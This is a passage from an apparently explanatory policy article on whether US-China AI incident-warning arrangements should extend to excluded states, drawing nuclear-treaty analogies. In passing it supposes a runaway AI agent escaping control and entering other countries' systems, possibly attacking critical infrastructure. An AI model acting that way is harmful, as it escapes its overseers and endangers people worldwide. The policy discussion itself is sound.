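| US-China incident channel | 2 | None |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | Qatar, Singapore |
| Pax Silica's founding declaration, June 2026 | 23 | Costa Rica, El Salvador, Finland, Norway, Panama, Qatar, Singapore |
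| Kyoto Vision | 17 | Bulgaria, Cyprus, New Zealand, Singapore |
| G20 | 19 | None |

The excluded states still bear the risks. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that a loss of control could harm people around the world, for example through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Bessent said the US-China talks are meant to prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems". That aim gives Washington good reason to warn Beijing about a runaway agent, but not to warn governments outside the talks, such as Kenya's.

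Nuclear history has examples of both bilateral and multilateral warning agreements. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. This reduced their risk of starting a war by mistake, but did not require them to warn other countries. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station found radioactive dust from Chernobyl on their shoes before the Soviet government had told anyone abroad about the accident. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires countries to notify any state that a nuclear accident could affect. The convention was open to all states and took far less time than the UN has spent on AI, but states adopted it only after a disaster.

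The incident channel is closer to the 1971 agreement, but that could change. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the mechanism sets a precedent other countries may follow, and the Center on International Cooperation suggests that small deals and coalitions might eventually come together in UN processes.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a treaty banning most nuclear tests. More than 100 states then signed it within months. Those states could accept or reject the text but not change it. France and China, which were developing their own nuclear weapons, did not sign.

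An incident agreement would be easier to extend to other states than the test ban, because a state that joined would get warnings without giving anything up. The United States and China could promise to alert any country whose systems an AI agent had entered. They could do this without creating a new institution or slowing their own AI development.
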